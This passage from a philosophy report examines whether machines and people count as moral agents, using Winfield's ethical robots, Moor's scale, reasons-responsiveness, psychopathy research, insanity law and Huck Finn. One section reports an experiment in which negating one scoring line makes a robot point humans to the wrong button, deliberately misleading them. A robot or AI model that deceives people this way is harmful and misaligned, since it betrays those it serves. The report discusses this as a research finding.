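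They calculated safety from the predicted distance d, in metres, between the human and the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the human's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, meaning the human would be within about 36 centimetres of the danger, that figure alone determined the action's score. Otherwise the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot was following an order.

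They ran four experiments with five trials each:

| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal was the dangerous table, and nobody gave it an order | It went to the safe table |
| The human ordered it to go to the dangerous table | It went there |
| The human walked towards the dangerous table | It blocked the human's path, though this brought it closer to the danger |
| The human ordered it to the safe table, then walked towards the dangerous one | It blocked the human's path first and then carried out the order |

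*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes five trials in which a robot running the same program encountered two humans in danger. In three of them, this robot also dithered, moving first towards one human and then switching to the other. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive".

Another variation addressed a weakness of the original rule, which would stop people from taking a risk even if they knew about it. The ethical robot called out "danger!", and if the robot standing in for a human replied "ok, understood", the ethical robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and didn't intervene. A considerate person might also warn a stranger and then let him go on, but she could tell whether he had understood the warning or was a small child repeating a phrase.

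### Changing one line of code

The same mechanism can be used against people just as easily. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two NAO robots play a guessing game with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human, and only the other, the ethical robot, had information about which button was right. The ethical robot could do nothing, go to either button or point to either button. Its forward model assumed that the human would go wherever the robot pointed.

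For each option the program predicted where both players would end up and gave each of them a value q, using the safety formula with d as the distance from the wrong button. A single line then turned the two values into a score for the option. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of this line:

| Version | Score for each option | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q(human) | Pointed to the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
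| Competitive | q(robot) | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | −q(human) | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

When the human is heading for the right button, q(human) will be close to 1 if the robot does nothing and about 0.08 if it points to the wrong button. The ethical version therefore leaves her alone. In the aggressive version, the scores are about −1 and −0.08, so the robot misleads her even though it gains nothing.

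Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who can build an ethical robot can also build an unethical one, and that engineers can't prevent this by themselves. They suggest that a robot could check its rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, so they call for regulation and legislation. Useful knowledge can often be used for harm, and what a doctor knows about drugs would also help a poisoner. But adding a minus sign to an ethical robot's code can make it unethical, and no change that simple would make a doctor poison people.

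The result changed Winfield's view of his own project. He had thought that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but he later wrote that the danger of someone tampering with a robot's ethics raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical machines. In his 2025 talk, he said that no ethical robots existed in the real world and that there were unlikely to be any for some years. In Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148 ethical robot behaviour with Alan Winfield* (2026), he discusses new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics, which are rules for the people who make robots. Other researchers still work on moral reasoning in machines. For example, *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a framework based on virtue ethics, the family of theories that start from good character instead of rules or consequences.

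### Moor's four levels

Winfield has also asked how ethical his robot was, using a scale that the philosopher James Moor introduced in 2006. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes these levels:

- **Ethical impact agents** have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the customer's balance and gives out the right amount is one.
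- **Explicit ethical agents** have general ethical principles, which they interpret to fit various situations. They can work out a reasonable solution when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** also have consciousness, free will and intentionality. Normal adults are the main example.

On Moor's scale, an ordinary thermostat is an ethical impact agent because it can leave someone cold. If its maker prevents it from letting a flat fall below 16 °C, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. Neither kind is close to being a moral agent, so Moor uses "ethical agent" much more broadly than this report uses "moral agent". Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether his scale is still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

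In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield argues that his robot is an explicit ethical agent because it simulates the consequences of its actions and uses ethical rules to choose between them. He doesn't consider it a full ethical agent, because it can't choose whether to follow those rules and can't justify its decisions afterwards. He calls it an "ethical zombie". In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he explains that it behaves well because of its programming, not by choice.

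Winfield's summary of full ethical agency mentions only making moral judgements and justifying them, and omits the consciousness, intentionality and free will on Moor's list. A machine that could explain its decisions well would therefore meet much of Winfield's version, but it might be no closer to meeting Moor's.

Calling the robot an explicit ethical agent is also generous. Moor expects such agents to handle a variety of situations, and in 2009 he thought sophisticated ones existed only in fiction. The e-puck dealt with a single kind of danger and often saved nobody when two people needed help. The humanoid could resolve a conflict between an order and someone's safety, but only because its designers had already ranked the two. Still, Moor (2007) accepts in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes only a matter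 of degree, and the robots seem to belong near that border.

After reading the 2014 paper, the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper pointed out that the robot is based on a consequentialist approach to ethics, which many philosophers reject. But she thought that any plausible moral theory must give some weight to consequences. She concluded that Winfield could make the more careful claim that his robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", without saying that it can work out the right thing to do overall.

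### A minimal moral agent or an incomplete account

Winfield's robot fits the two-part account of moral agency almost exactly, because it predicts the consequences of its actions and evaluates them by a general rule about harm. That rule takes priority over the robot's goal and its safety. So either the robot is a very modest moral agent, or the account is incomplete.

People who accept the robot as a minimal moral agent can say that moral agency comes in degrees. The robot responds to one morally important consideration and ignores the rest, like a beginner at chess who sees only threats to her queen. Moor notes that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, and asks why a machine should need them to make good ethical decisions. He would judge the machine's competence by comparing its decisions with people's and, better still, by asking it to justify them. The decisions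 of Winfield's robot could be compared with people's, but the robot could not justify them.

This reading separates moral agency from responsibility, a separation that the machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson accept in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They say that an ethical machine can make ethical decisions and act on them, but lacks the qualities that allow us to hold people morally responsible, so the blame for what it does should fall on its designers and builders. This fits the dithering robot. It would be silly to blame it for the 14 runs in which it saved nobody, but reasonable to ask its makers why they hadn't given it a way to choose. However, a moral agent in the sense adopted here is something that others can hold to moral standards, so the Andersons' machines don't qualify.

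The alternative is to say that the two-part account is incomplete. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. But we can accept that the robot acts and still doubt that it acts morally. Its map of the arena was fixed in advance, so if the hole had become harmless, the robot would have kept rescuing people from it until someone edited the map. It also could not tell a human from a wheeled robot that its makers had labelled as human. Winfield remarks that his robots arguably "do not know about anything".

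A defender of the minimal reading can reply that these are gaps in the robot's knowledge, which better sensors and a better simulator might fill. The aggressive version is harder to explain as a lack of knowledge. A woman who used to help her friends at cards and now cheats them is still a moral agent, and we blame her partly because she can still see that cheating is wrong. When Vanderelst and Winfield added the minus sign, the robot had no remaining standard by which misleading the human was wrong, and no way to reject the change. This favours the view that the account is incomplete. Better foresight wouldn't complete it, because the aggressive robot predicted outcomes just as well as the ethical robot did.

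## Whether moral judgement governs what the agent does

Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot chose the actions it had evaluated as worst. A machine could also judge correctly what is right and then choose its action without using that judgement.

Suppose the heating controller in the building with the shared boiler runs two programs. One forecasts the temperature of both flats and applies the two rules from the cold night: the owner mustn't leave anyone below 16 °C for his own comfort, and he must keep his promises. It correctly concludes that the owner should choose option B, which holds both flats at 17 °C, and records this in a log. The other program runs the heating and never reads the log. It picks whichever option keeps the owner's flat closest to 20 °C. Options A and C tie, so it takes A, the first on its list, and the neighbour's flat falls to 12 °C.

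This system satisfies the two-part account as worded. But its evaluation makes no difference to the neighbour, who is as cold as she would be without the first program. The account needs a third part that links judgement to action.

### Changing the moral facts

We can test whether moral judgement governs an action by changing a morally relevant fact, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the action changes. Suppose a second controller does read the log, and chooses the option that keeps the occupied flats warmest from those the rules permit.

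| What changes | Options the rules permit | Controller that ignores the log | Controller that reads the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | A | B |
| The neighbour is away and her flat is empty | A and B | A | A |
| The other tenant releases the owner from his promise | B and C | A | C |
| The neighbour repaints her kitchen | B | A | B |

Both controllers choose A when the neighbour is away, so that night alone wouldn't tell them apart. The last row checks whether a controller also responds to differences that aren't moral reasons, as it would if it changed its choice because of the paint.

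People are harder to test. A tenant who turns his heating down for his neighbour's sake and a tenant who only fears her complaints will both turn it up again when she goes away. To tell them apart, we would need her to be at home and get cold when the heating is turned up, but have no way of finding out why.

The controller that reads the log passes the test, and it wouldn't be hard to build. Winfield's robots had the same link, since their danger scores determined where they went. So a mere regulator can have this third part, at least for the facts its rules mention.

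### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base their theory of moral responsibility on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons (receptivity) and to act on them, so that different reasons can lead to different actions (reactivity). They apply both parts to the "mechanism" behind an action, the kind of process that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation. When we imagine the agent facing different reasons, we must keep that process the same. If a man hits someone during a seizure, it doesn't matter that he would have held back if he had been deliberating.

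Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what the theory requires of the mechanism:

- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to act otherwise and recognises it, and these situations form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity.** There is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act otherwise and acts otherwise for that reason.

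Their example of a pattern is someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would presumably see that $5 million was too much. But if she would not see that $6 million was also too much, we would doubt that she understood prices, and Todd and Tognazzini would not hold her responsible for buying the ticket.

Fischer and Ravizza require less reactivity (acting on reasons) than receptivity (recognising them) because people often do wrong while knowing better. If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, since such a person has failed to act on one. But it isn't enough for an agent to recognise and act on a sufficient reason in a single imaginable case. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets that minimal standard but doesn't seem responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza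 call this the problem of strange patterns. They therefore require the agent to recognise reasons in a pattern, but to act on a sufficient reason in only one imaginable case.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism need only react to one reason to act otherwise, because reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged this with the example of Fred, who has stayed indoors for ten years because he fears leaving his house, and who misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone if the house had been on fire, because he fears fires even more, so he seems to meet the condition. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza accept that he does. They distinguish his strong urges from irresistible ones, and say that he is morally responsible for staying at home but probably not blameworthy.

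That answer relies on an unusually weak sense of "responsible". Fred's ability to leave the house to escape a fire is poor evidence that he could have left it for a wedding. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring that the agent react in more than one situation. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, instead treat responsibility as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how much circumstances would have to change for the agent to act on a sufficient reason. They compare two friends who each break a promise to collect you from the airport. Marcia is depressed and can hardly get off the couch, while Thomas wants to watch a film he has already seen many times. Both would have gone out for a million dollars, but Thomas would presumably have gone for much less, so he is more to blame.

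An agent can be receptive to moral reasons in general and still be unable to recognise the one that counts against his action. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see that yours is. His pattern of recognition is nearly perfect, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. One repair they consider is to require that the agent could have recognised the actual reason against what he did. A test of a machine should likewise check whether it can recognise the reason against the particular action being judged. Otherwise, a heating controller whose rule covered every flat except the frail neighbour's would pass many versions of the test while still letting her flat get cold.

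Semler divides the capacity into three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, recognise them as reasons, and have "regulative control", the ability to change its decisions in light of those reasons. Semler's example is Aleks, who can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He might notice the bystander and see that an injury is a moral matter without counting it against the short route. Or he might know that causing pain is a reason against an action but be bad at recognising pain in people's faces. An agent shows regulative control when it is dividing money between two people and changes the shares on learning that one has stolen from the other.

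Semler's first two components together roughly match Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity, and the third resembles their reactivity. The shared vocabulary can mislead, because Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, uses "regulative control" in a different sense, to mean the genuine ability to do otherwise. He denies that responsibility requires this ability. For him, what an agent would do if the reasons were different matters only because it describes the process that actually produced the action. On that view, a program can be responsive to reasons even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

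Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, says everyone accepts that moral agency requires the capacity to respond to moral reasons. He argues that a machine could in principle have this capacity, but that it would not be responsible for its actions if it relied on other people's moral judgement. The controller that reads the log relies completely on its programmer's judgement.

### Weakness of will

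Someone can be capable of acting on her judgement and still fail to do so. *Weakness of Will* describes someone who has another glass of wine while judging that it would be better, all things considered, to refrain. Philosophers usually treat this as a failure of rationality, which makes sense only if the drinker is capable of acting on her judgement, so a system without that capacity isn't weak-willed.

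Weakness of will is hard to distinguish from compulsion. The philosopher Gary Watson imagines a woman who takes a drink that will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. If she is reckless, she accepts this. If she is weak or compulsive, she drinks against her better judgement, but in the compulsive case she does so because of a desire she can't resist. We normally blame her in the first two cases and excuse her in the third. But Watson doubts that we can separate the last two by asking whether she could have resisted, because the weak woman may have been just as unable to. He instead counts her as weak if she gives in because she lacks the self-control we can reasonably expect of anyone, and as compulsive if even someone with normal self-control would have given in.

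In *Rational Capacities*, Michael Smith tries to find the difference in the woman herself. *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (Hieronymi, 2007) explains that he starts with John, who fails to answer a question in the middle of an argument. In one version, the answer comes to John on the drive home, and he is annoyed that he didn't think of it. In another he learns it later from reading, and in a third it occurs to him by a fluke. Smith holds that only the first John could have answered at the time, because only he would have answered a whole range of slightly different questions, and because a single structure in his brain explains all those answers.

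To apply this test to the drinker, we vary her situation in many small ways. She has the capacity for self-control if she would usually have stopped when the glass was fuller, the hour later or the obligation more pressing. This test is better than Fischer and Ravizza's, which relies on a single situation. It also gives the more natural result that Fred, who would leave the house for a fire and hardly anything else, lacks the capacity to control whether he leaves.

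Hieronymi questions why blame should depend on such a specific ability. People usually learn to write or sing better because somebody demands more of them than they can yet do, and a choir doesn't change the score to suit each singer. She thinks moral demands can work in the same way, so a selfish adult may be to blame for being inconsiderate even if he can't yet do better. In her view, he needs only the general capacities for relating to other people, such as forming intentions and recognising that others have beliefs and intentions too. *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* also rejects the usual appeal to whether a desire can be resisted. It proposes that a weak-willed person would, on reflection, give some weight to acting on her desire, for its own sake or for some further aim, while a compulsive person would want only to get rid of the desire.

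Hieronymi's objection is strong against making blame depend on what a person could do at a particular moment. It is weaker against the use of Smith's test here, which is to find out whether an agent's moral judgements can affect its actions at all.

A system can pass Smith's test and still lapse for reasons other than weakness of will. Suppose a loose wire makes the better controller fail to follow the log one night in twenty. The controller would still pass, because it would follow the log in most variations of the situation and a single structure would explain why, but its lapses would be malfunctions. The drinker gives in to a competing desire and can guard against it, for example by pouring away the rest of the bottle, whereas the controller has no competing desire and no way to guard against the fault.

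### A patient who reasoned well and lived badly

In some people, brain damage seems to weaken the link between moral judgement and action. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported the well-known case of EVR, a successful professional and respected family man until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of the ventromedial frontal lobes, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. His intelligence remained above average, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt after a foolish business venture, divorced twice and could take hours to choose a restaurant.

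Saver and Damasio gave him standard tests of social reasoning, in which he had to think of ways to handle awkward situations, foresee the consequences of actions, plan the steps towards a social goal and discuss moral dilemmas like those Kohlberg used. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later described such a patient listing many sensible options and then saying that he still wouldn't know what to do.

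EVR's case is close to a human version of the controller with the unread log, but it involves only one patient and differs in two ways. His trouble was mainly imprudence and indecision, so the case shows a gap between practical reasoning in general and action, and only indirectly a gap between moral judgement and action. The tests also told him what the problem was and asked for an answer in words, whereas in daily life he had to notice the problem himself and choose one option. He may therefore have had difficulty with Semler's first component as well as her third.

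When the same region is damaged very early, the outcome seems to be worse. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two young adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole, and unlike EVR, both did badly on tests of moral reasoning. EVR seems to have still reasoned well because he had learned his principles before the damage, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two early-damage patients. The link from judgement to action may also help people to develop good judgement.

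### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, deceit and a lack of remorse, seems to be a more directly moral example. Researchers usually assess it in prisoners, using a checklist scored from an interview and the prisoner's records.

In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave Turiel's test, which separates moral rules from conventions, to a small group of psychopathic offenders. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that they tended to say no transgression would be acceptable, whoever allowed it, and so treated conventions as moral rules. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy, which he thought kept psychopaths from seeing a victim's suffering as a reason that holds regardless of authority. But the prisoners might have called everything seriously wrong because they wanted to appear reformed.

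Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners had to pick out these acts, so calling every act a moral wrong would not help. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

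*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people judged moral dilemmas. All three groups judged harms that required physical contact to be less permissible than harms at a distance, and the psychopaths showed the same pattern of answers as the other groups. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care about the difference.

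The experiment can't fully support that title. It included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several are also an odd measure of knowing right from wrong, since decent people disagree about them. However, later work with larger samples has not overturned the main result. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. The relationship may be small partly because different components of psychopathy push people's answers in opposite directions.

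Other experiments have found differences in some kinds of moral judgement. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harms more permissible than other prisoners did. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. It studied members of the public rather than prisoners, examined judgements about causing emotional distress separately from those about physical harm, and found an effect of psychopathy.

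*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* provides the most direct evidence of a gap between judgement and action. In the study, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas and said whether it was acceptable to do something harmful for a greater good, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is what one would expect if the traits weakened the link between judgement and action without changing judgement. But the students only said what they would do, and few students are psychopaths.

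All these results depend on whether a person who says that something is wrong is stating her own standard or repeating what she knows other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews an experiment that separated the two by having some American participants judge whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with different levels of psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in what they believe society accepts.

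Many philosophers are internalists about moral motivation, which means they think that sincerely judging an act to be wrong brings at least some motivation not to do it. For an internalist, a man who says that stealing is wrong but isn't moved by this hasn't made a moral judgement. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means only "what others call wrong". Internalists would say the same of the program that writes in the log. On their view, the link between judgement and action would be part of evaluation, so the two-part account would already include it. Externalists reply that we can imagine someone who knows what morality demands and feels no pull towards it. Whichever side is right, a definition that doesn't mention the link leaves it unclear whether the agent needs one.

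The studies give fairly good evidence that most psychopathic offenders can tell which acts count as wrong, which is close to Semler's first component. They give much less evidence about whether these offenders treat the wrongness of an act as a reason for themselves, which is the second component. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy shows there are at least two systems for recognising reasons, and that reactivity, the capacity to act on reasons, divides in the same way. If so, a man who wouldn't rob someone in front of a police officer has shown only that he can act on a reason of self-interest. If reactivity were a single capacity, his restraint would also show that he can act on his victim's fear.

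### What criminal law asks

The best-known legal test of insanity dates from 1843, after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten, on the ground of insanity, of murdering Edward Drummond, the prime minister's private secretary. The House of Lords asked the judges to state the law, and they answered that the accused has a defence if a disease of the mind left him unable to know "the nature and quality of the act" or, if he did know that, unable to know that the act was wrong.

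These two questions nearly match the two-part account. A man who cuts somebody's throat believing he is slicing bread doesn't know the nature of his act, so he can't foresee its result. Another man may know that he is killing someone but still be too deluded to see that it is wrong. The match isn't exact, because "wrong" can mean legally wrong. In 1952 an English court upheld the conviction of Windle, who had killed his suicidal wife with aspirin and told the police that he supposed they would hang him for it. It didn't matter whether he thought the act morally right, because he knew it was against the law.

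The M'Naghten rules don't cover whether people can act on their judgement of right and wrong. The American Law Institute added a test of this in its Model Penal Code of 1962, a set of model laws for the American states. Under the code, people are not responsible if mental disease leaves them without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that their conduct is wrong or to conform it to the law. Appreciating that an act is wrong takes more than being able to say that it is. This requirement might help a psychopath, except that the code doesn't count a disorder as a mental disease if it shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

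The question about conforming has been the hardest to keep in legal tests. In 1982 a jury applying a test of this kind acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, and two years later Congress removed the question from the federal test. The American Psychiatric Association had argued that psychiatrists can't reliably distinguish an impulse that someone could not resist from one that he did not resist, which is Watson's problem again. American courts have sometimes asked whether the accused would have done the same with a police officer beside him, but that covers only one imagined situation, like Fred's fire.

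In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the United States Supreme Court considered whether a state can also leave out the question about wrongness. James Kahler shot dead his estranged wife, their two daughters and his wife's grandmother. Kansas let him argue that mental illness had kept him from forming the intention to kill, but he could not avoid conviction by showing that he couldn't tell the killings were wrong. He could raise that only at sentencing. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution's guarantee of due process doesn't require states to acquit people who could not recognise that their crime was morally wrong. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that states have long used different tests of insanity and may choose between them.

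The Court therefore decided what the Constitution requires of states, not whether someone who can't tell right from wrong deserves blame. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw no moral difference between two men who each shoot someone because of a delusion. One thinks the victim is a dog, while the other knows the victim is a person but thinks a dog has ordered him to shoot. Kansas could acquit the first man, because he didn't intend to kill a person, but would convict the second.

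## Acting well without stated principles or forecasts

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck does right by helping Jim escape slavery, though he believes he is doing wrong. If he deserves credit for it, people can act well without judging their actions by sound moral principles, and the two-part account may require too much of moral agents. Some philosophers deny that moral judgement needs principles at all. People also often act well without having time to work out the consequences first.

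### A boy who thinks he is doing wrong

Huck is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. He decides to report Jim and sets off for the shore in a canoe, while Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels wretched because he is sure he has done wrong.

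Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality. All the reasons Huck can think of favour turning Jim in. Against them he has only a feeling, which Bennett doesn't consider a judgement about what he ought to do. Bennett thinks we should live by principles as well as sympathy. A mother acting on sympathy alone might keep the doctor away because she can't bear her sick child's screams, and principles help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed. But he thinks we should revise a principle if we can't stomach what it leads to. Huck never considers this. He assumes his society's morality is the only one, so he gives up on morality altogether.

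Bennett's reading fits the two-part account easily, because on that reading a feeling overpowered Huck's judgement and the result happened to be good. Arpaly's reading in *Moral Worth*, which also became a chapter of her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, is harder to fit. She argues that people deserve praise for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right. By this standard, Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only to protect his profits, doesn't deserve praise, even if the profit motive always produced fair prices.

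Wanting to do the right thing isn't enough to deserve praise either. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara and holds back only because she is Jewish. He does the right thing because he believes it is right, but he deserves no praise, because her being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong.

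Huck is the opposite case. On the raft he keeps noticing that Jim thinks, talks and worries much as he does, and he once surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He never concludes that Jim is a person like him, but Arpaly thinks that what he notices is largely why he can't betray Jim. If so, Huck acts for a moral reason without deliberating from a principle or believing that he is doing right.

Arpaly describes a less dramatic case in a more recent paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*. Ted says that he doesn't care much about morality but wants his friends to be happy. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink because he correctly expects it to help her relax and talk, although he believes that drinking is immoral. Ted predicts the consequences of his action, and Huck knows well enough what will happen to Jim if he tells, so the two cases challenge only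 the second half of the account, evaluation by moral principles.

Arpaly argues that philosophers have to choose between praising Ted and praising people who act well because they want to do what is right, though many would like to praise both. If wanting to do right earns praise, it should also excuse someone who honestly tries to do right and gets it wrong, such as a sincere believer in slavery who returns a runaway. The same reasoning should deny praise to someone who does the right thing while honestly believing it is wrong. Someone who gives a man vitamins, believing they are poison, gets no credit for improving his health, and by the same logic Huck and Ted would get no credit either.

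### Credit without full moral agency

Critics doubt that Huck fits this description. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, quotes a script that Twain later prepared for public readings, in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. This Huck is confused, not acting against a settled judgement. Holton accepts that people can do something reliably without knowing it. Few cyclists realise, for example, that they begin a right turn by briefly steering left. But he thinks that people rarely respond to moral reasons without any awareness of them, because most of us want to think well of ourselves and would notice such a flattering explanation of what we did.

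Huck may instead have a principle he can't state. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) objects that Arpaly mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for unknowing responsiveness to moral reasons. *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic* (2008) connects Huck's empathy with a principle of justice. One test is how far his concern extends. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that when Jim talks of freeing his wife and children, Huck shows no sympathy for them and feels sorry for the man who owns them. Huck does disapprove of selling family members separately, so he isn't indifferent to enslaved people in general. But whatever moves him to protect Jim doesn't extend nearly as far as a principle of justice would.

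It doesn't even protect Jim for long. Late in the novel, Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer turn Jim's escape from a locked cabin into a three-week game. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of a candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick trick worked. Clarke concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome the assumptions they grew up with. Arpaly can reply that her argument needs only a possible boy with the motives she describes, whether or not Twain's Huck has them. That is fair, but such a boy might be just as unreliable if he never reflected on why he had protected Jim.

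A defender of the two-part account can therefore give Huck credit for saving Jim without saying that he showed full moral agency. Huck can't justify what he did, even to himself, or learn from it how to treat the next runaway. Nailer's basic account of moral agency, which builds on Arpaly's work, doesn't require either ability.

Huck can also predict consequences and judge actions by moral principles, since he judges himself harshly by the ones he was taught. So he satisfies the two-part account, although his best action didn't come from the abilities it describes. To find out whether a moral agent needs principles at all, we have to consider judgement that doesn't use them.

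### Can moral judgement do without principles?

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on moral principles. He argues that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the pleasure that a village fair would give people is a reason to hold it, but the pleasure that a crowd would take in a public hanging is a reason against holding the hanging in public. If all moral reasons can change direction like this, a rule such as "pleasure counts in favour" will sometimes mislead us, and we have to look at each case as a whole.

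Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can reply that "pleasure" is too rough a description, and that perhaps innocent pleasure always counts in favour of an action. Particularists will ask what makes a pleasure innocent. Generalists can't answer that it counts in favour, because that would make their principle circular.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have a better reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006), which is that a principle can itself specify when a reason changes direction. Suppose that p is the amount of pleasure an event would cause, and s is 1 if people would be enjoying someone's suffering and 0 if they wouldn't. A simple principle could then say:

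contribution to the event's value = p × (1 − 2s)

The contribution is p at the fair and −p at the hanging, which a heating controller could calculate. So reasons changing direction doesn't show that there are no principles. The particularist also has to claim that the exceptions never run out, which is much harder to establish.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that wrong actions must share a pattern. We learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, often in the same way as other people, which would be a mystery if wrong actions had nothing in common. Particularists can answer that we also recognise a family resemblance between faces without being able to say what the resemblance consists in.

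This dispute matters less to the two-part account than it might seem to. Even if the generalists are right about the pattern, people may be able to follow it without stating it, much as they speak grammatically without knowing the rules. A moral judge needs the ability to assess new cases correctly, and "evaluates them against moral principles" acceptably describes this ability only if the principles can be implicit.

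### What a trained intuition can contain

Predictions may be implicit too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements are mostly gut reactions, which we defend with reasons afterwards. The philosopher Peter Railton responded in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that gut reactions can be intelligent. In his view, the emotional system learns from experience what to expect from an action and how good or bad that would be, and it corrects these expectations when things turn out differently. A person with well-trained intuition may therefore respond to likely consequences without consciously thinking about them.

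A card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported in 1997 is consistent with this account. Players drew from four decks, two of which paid larger wins but lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to avoid the losing decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose one, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the region damaged in EVR, did neither. But in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew more about the decks than the original researchers had thought. The game is therefore better evidence that feelings convey expectations than that people are unaware of those expectations.

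Not all fast reactions involve a prediction. In Cushman's theory, some reflect a value stored for the action itself. We can tell the two kinds apart by changing the outcome, as with rats whose food has lost its value. Suppose an experienced carer grabs the arm of an unsteady patient whenever he starts to stand up. One day he is wearing a harness that won't let him fall. If she sees the harness and holds back as quickly as she would have grabbed him, her reaction probably depended on expecting a fall. If she sees it and grabs him anyway, her reaction may be only a habit.

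If Railton is right, the two-part account can cover the carer's quick response. Her expectation of a fall is the prediction, and her alarm is the evaluation. The sick feeling that stopped Huck could likewise combine an expectation of what would happen to Jim with a sense of how terrible it would be.

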